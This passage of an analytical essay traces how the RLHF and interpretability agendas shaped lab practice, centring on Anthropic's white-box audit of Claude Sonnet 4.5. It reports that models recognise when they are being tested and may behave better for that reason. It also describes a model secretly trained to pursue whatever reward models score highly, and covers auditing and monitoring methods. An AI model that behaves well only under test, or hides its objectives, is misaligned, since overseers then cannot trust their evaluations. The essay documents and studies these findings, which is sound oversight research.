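Most large labs now use RLHF as one step among several. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, so that AI feedback replaces human feedback on harmfulness. Direct preference optimization later removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason largely through rewards for answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. During 2025 researchers extended this to tasks without a single right answer by having a model grade each attempt against written criteria. Labs still use human preferences too. For example, users' ratings went into OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

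This history is weak evidence about whether the agenda was necessary in 2022, because a substitute that arrived in 2025 could not have trained a chatbot in 2022. But it suggests that the upper end of the five-year range for hastening is too long, since labs would presumably have found another way to make their models pleasant to talk to by 2025 or so if nobody had worked on human feedback.

These substitutes are weaker evidence of an independent route if they descend from RLHF. Direct preference optimization starts from the mathematics of RLHF, and Constitutional AI replaces people's judgments with a model's inside the same procedure, so both are poor evidence. Christiano says his team discussed such a replacement at the time, expecting that models might one day predict people's preferences well enough to make collecting them unnecessary. DeepSeek's checkable rewards owe more to ordinary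 reinforcement learning, but they would not have produced ChatGPT alone. The version of R1 trained only on those rewards wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek added supervised training and a reward model for helpfulness before releasing its main model.

### Documents that would settle most

The public evidence leaves two weak points, the value of the reinforcement-learning step and the plans of other labs. In rough order of usefulness, a historian should ask for:

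- OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT before release. The company trained a supervised version first, so it probably compared the two, including how often each one gave offensive or dangerous answers. A small gap would nearly establish the supervised rival, and a large gap in bad answers would support Habryka even if the good answers were equally good.
- Google's and Meta's research plans from 2020 to 2022. A proposal to train a language model with human preferences, dated before the InstructGPT paper and by someone with no link to its authors, would strongly favour product needs. A rejected proposal would be just as interesting, especially if it gave the reason.
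- Microsoft's training records for Bing's chatbot, which would replace Gwern's guess with a fact.
- Schulman's proposals from 2020 and 2021 for his work on language models, with their references. They would show whether he started from the human-preference papers or from his own interest in reinforcement learning.
- The requests for contractors and computing time behind InstructGPT. If the product team asked first, commercial demand was already there in 2021. If the alignment team had to persuade the product team, the 0.25 in the table looks about right.

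## The methods applied to a lab practice: interpretability in checks before release

Most of the evidence that would settle the RLHF case is in company files. The public record is fuller for checks before release, because AI companies describe them in system cards. The outcome to explain is that a company examines a model's internal computations before releasing it and reports what it found. Behavioural tests don't count, and neither does reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

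### What the companies report

The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in late September 2025. The card describes a "white-box" audit, in which researchers examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, this was the first such audit of a frontier language model.

The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into readable parts. If h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one point in a text, the autoencoder approximates it as

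h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and almost all the f's are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one on invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text were among those that had grown most.

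This suggested that the model increasingly recognised when it was being tested, and might be behaving well for that reason. The researchers therefore chose 14 directions in the model's activity that seemed to represent this recognition, pushed the activity away from each in turn, and repeated the tests.

| Test | Model mentions that it may be a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
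|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the invented temptations, pushing against ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model did not alone explain the increase. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's improvement over its predecessors.

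*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists deployment among the decisions that interpretability can inform. Anthropic doesn't report that the audit changed the model or its release, but it concluded from the audit that tests should be more realistic and that white-box audits should become standard.

The closest case to a changed decision came in October 2025, with the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it left out the full results of one test suite because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company expected that it also recognised tests without saying so. The Sonnet audit had investigated that kind of silent recognition, but the model's open remarks might have been enough reason to leave out the results.

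Anthropic has since repeated the practice. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods it used on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

The alignment and monitoring chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draw their evidence from behavioural tests, simulated work and monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says it is investigating monitoring of internal activity. The card also contains the sentence "We use probes to identify refusals", which the commentary *GPT-6 Astra* quotes. In interpretability, a probe is a small classifier that reads internal activity, but elsewhere the word can mean any test question, so its use here is weak evidence of a link to interpretability.

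In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described monitoring a model's written reasoning as "complementing interpretability research", but this doesn't establish that the company used either method before a release. Its published results can be too brief to show whether it did. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company gave only a quick summary of that model's safety tests.

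### From a forum post to an audit

In November 2019 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, posted a summary of the views of Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI. According to the summary, Olah thought developers could examine a finished model before deployment and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, and Hubinger later joined him there.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the exercise that came closest to a rehearsal for an audit before release. One team secretly trained a model to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when it knew the scores were flawed. Four other teams then tried to discover this objective. The three that succeeded had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The teams used sparse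 autoencoders but also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

A later replication by Anthropic has the same gap. Behavioural attempts to expose the new model failed, and the researchers found a relevant internal feature. But they ran no contest between auditors and were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that audits take researchers a lot of time and that it is hard to tell what an audit missed.

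Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, published a paper on sparse autoencoders in language models in September 2023, a few weeks before Olah's group did. The tool would therefore have been available at about the same time without Anthropic's paper. But both groups were working on a problem that Anthropic had described in 2022, so the similar timing is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the wider agenda. Cunningham later joined Anthropic too, and worked on the hidden-objective exercise.

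By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025, the month of Anthropic's exercise, that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. It had found that they did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. Google's researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had examples to train a probe on, while Anthropic was looking for changes it had not specified. Google's team acknowledged that autoencoders might still help with that kind of search.

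Sonnet 4.5's audit also relied on simpler methods. Four of the 14 directions came from the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, such as a "real" and a "fictional" scenario. Alexander Turner and colleagues had popularised this technique in 2023 without autoencoders. Another method, which exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs, came from the start-up Goodfire. Anyone who credits "interpretability" with the audit therefore has to say whether that means Olah's programme or everyone who studies models from the inside.

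### Laws, outside evaluators and reputation

One rival explanation is that Anthropic needed a more thorough alignment check to satisfy outsiders, and added interpretability because it had the staff. Anthropic was under some outside pressure. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 29 September, the day Anthropic released the model.

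But these rules seem to call for checks in general, not this one in particular. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has headings for model evaluations, independent assessors and model reports, and a company could probably complete them all using behavioural tests. Evaluators are a more plausible influence on the audit's topic. Fortune (2025) reported that both outside evaluators and Anthropic's own had examined how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

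The next table shows how this rival explanation scores against the agenda. "Both" means the researchers wanted the audit and outside pressure helped them get it approved.

| Evidence | Agenda | Outside pressure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda's leaders proposed checks before release in 2019 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic rehearsed an audit six months earlier | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI and Google, under similar pressure and with interpretability teams, had published no comparable audit | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
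| The audit centred on a problem that outsiders also studied | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All four together | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.105 |

With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 47 per cent for the agenda alone, 4 per cent for outside pressure alone and 49 per cent for both. The third row relies on the absence of a published audit, but a company could have run one without publishing it. Doubling that row's 0.25 raises the probability of outside pressure alone only to 8 per cent. The evidence is good that the agenda played a part, but nearly useless for deciding whether outside pressure did too.

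### Would behavioural tests have been enough?

Behavioural tests did show that the model recognised tests, because it often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic says it focused the audit on this question because such remarks became more common during training and the internal features grew.

Behavioural tests could not easily show how much this recognition mattered. If researchers discard every trial in which the model mentions a test, fewer than 20 of the 100 invented-temptation prompts remain. Even with 20 trials and no misbehaviour, the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 14 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95 per cent confidence), so the result would not rule out the 8–9 per cent that appeared when researchers suppressed recognition. Discarding trials also fails if the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

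The 8–9 per cent isn't an estimate of how the model behaves in real use, though. Anthropic concedes that the altered model may have been reasoning less well, and can't rule out that some directions mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. The features also predicted poorly which unaltered trials would go wrong.

A company with more realistic tests can learn more without examining a model's internals. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and found 53 per cent fewer serious problems than with the previous model. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, and the previous model in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so test recognition does not seem to explain the reduction.

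This method depends on models writing down what they notice, which is becoming less reliable. Astra followed instructions to write its reasoning in a particular way 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, on reasoning of similar length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. If OpenAI starts examining internal activity before each release, the failure of this method will be a strong rival explanation to the agenda, though the agenda may have made the new checks quicker to build.

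### Companies with and without interpretability teams

| Company | Interpretability research before 2025 | Use that the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A large programme led by a co-founder | Audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview before release |
| OpenAI | Studies of image models in 2020 and sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 in 2024 | Internal monitoring under investigation in September 2026 |
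| Google DeepMind | A dedicated team, which released a large set of autoencoders in 2024 | Probes that informed safeguards against misuse of Gemini, reported in January 2026 |
| xAI | Little published | Behavioural measures of honesty and sycophancy for Grok 4 in 2025 |

Having an interpretability team doesn't seem to be enough to produce this practice. OpenAI continued interpretability research after Olah left, and in 2025 its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after training, much as Anthropic did. Google used its interpretability findings in safeguards that run while people use the product, where a fast detector for a known problem is more useful than a broad search.

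Anthropic differs in how much its leaders cared about this use. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The founders' interest could have led to both the large team and the audit, which would make the team's size a poor explanation of the practice. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of the founders' interest from that of team size, and xAI differs from the others in too many ways to serve as a control.

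### One employer on both sides

In the RLHF case, several companies could have adopted the method or ignored it. Here, the people who pursued the agenda and the people who adopted the practice mostly worked for the same company. Citations between them are close to self-citations, and the link from paper to experiment may have needed only a conversation. Adoption is also weaker evidence that the lab judged the method worth using than it would be for an outsider's method, because a lab may use its own researchers' method partly to give them something to do.

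It also makes the counterfactual harder to specify. Removing Olah's agenda means removing a co-founder, without whom Anthropic might have differed in many other ways. A smaller change is to suppose that sparse autoencoders had failed when Anthropic tried them on a large model in 2024, and its researchers had turned to simpler tools, as Google's did. They could still have used the contrasting prompts to suppress the model's recognition of tests. They would have lost the search that found the growing features, but the model's own remarks already pointed to the problem. This suggests that the autoencoder work shaped how the audit was done but was probably not necessary for an audit to happen.

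### Documents that advertise and change

A system card is also publicity. One reader calculated in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* that the white-box section ran to 26 pages, longer than any chapter except the alignment assessment that contains it. A company that markets itself on safety would want to publish such a section whether or not the work affected the release. The card's claims to be first and to have found no sophisticated deception therefore deserve somewhat less trust. Its admission that the features explained little of the variation between trials is more credible, because it makes the work look less impressive.

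The documents also change after publication. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card lists revisions on three dates in September 2026. One revision removed a chart "to reduce confusion" and another corrected health scores. Anthropic lists corrections to benchmark scores in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone quoting either card needs to say which version they used.

Safety frameworks, in which companies commit to particular tests, are worse. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions from the developers that had revised theirs and checked whether each company's own account identified each important change. Companies did not fully identify 64 per cent of the changes and gave no indication of 30 per cent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies did not fully identify 70 per cent of these, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened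 one. Language models did the initial coding and the reliability checks, and nobody other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

Some companies make this easier to check than others. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2, and Google DeepMind lists dates for all four versions of its framework. But Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label, and Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive. If a framework promised internal checks in 2025 and the current copy doesn't mention them, a historian with only the current copy would conclude that the company had never promised any.

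Even the Sonnet 4.5 card has a small discrepancy of this kind. The reader who counted its pages cites the white-box section as 7.4, but it is 7.6 in Anthropic's online copy. The reader may have made a mistake, or Anthropic may have added material and renumbered the sections. An archived copy from the week of release would show which happened.
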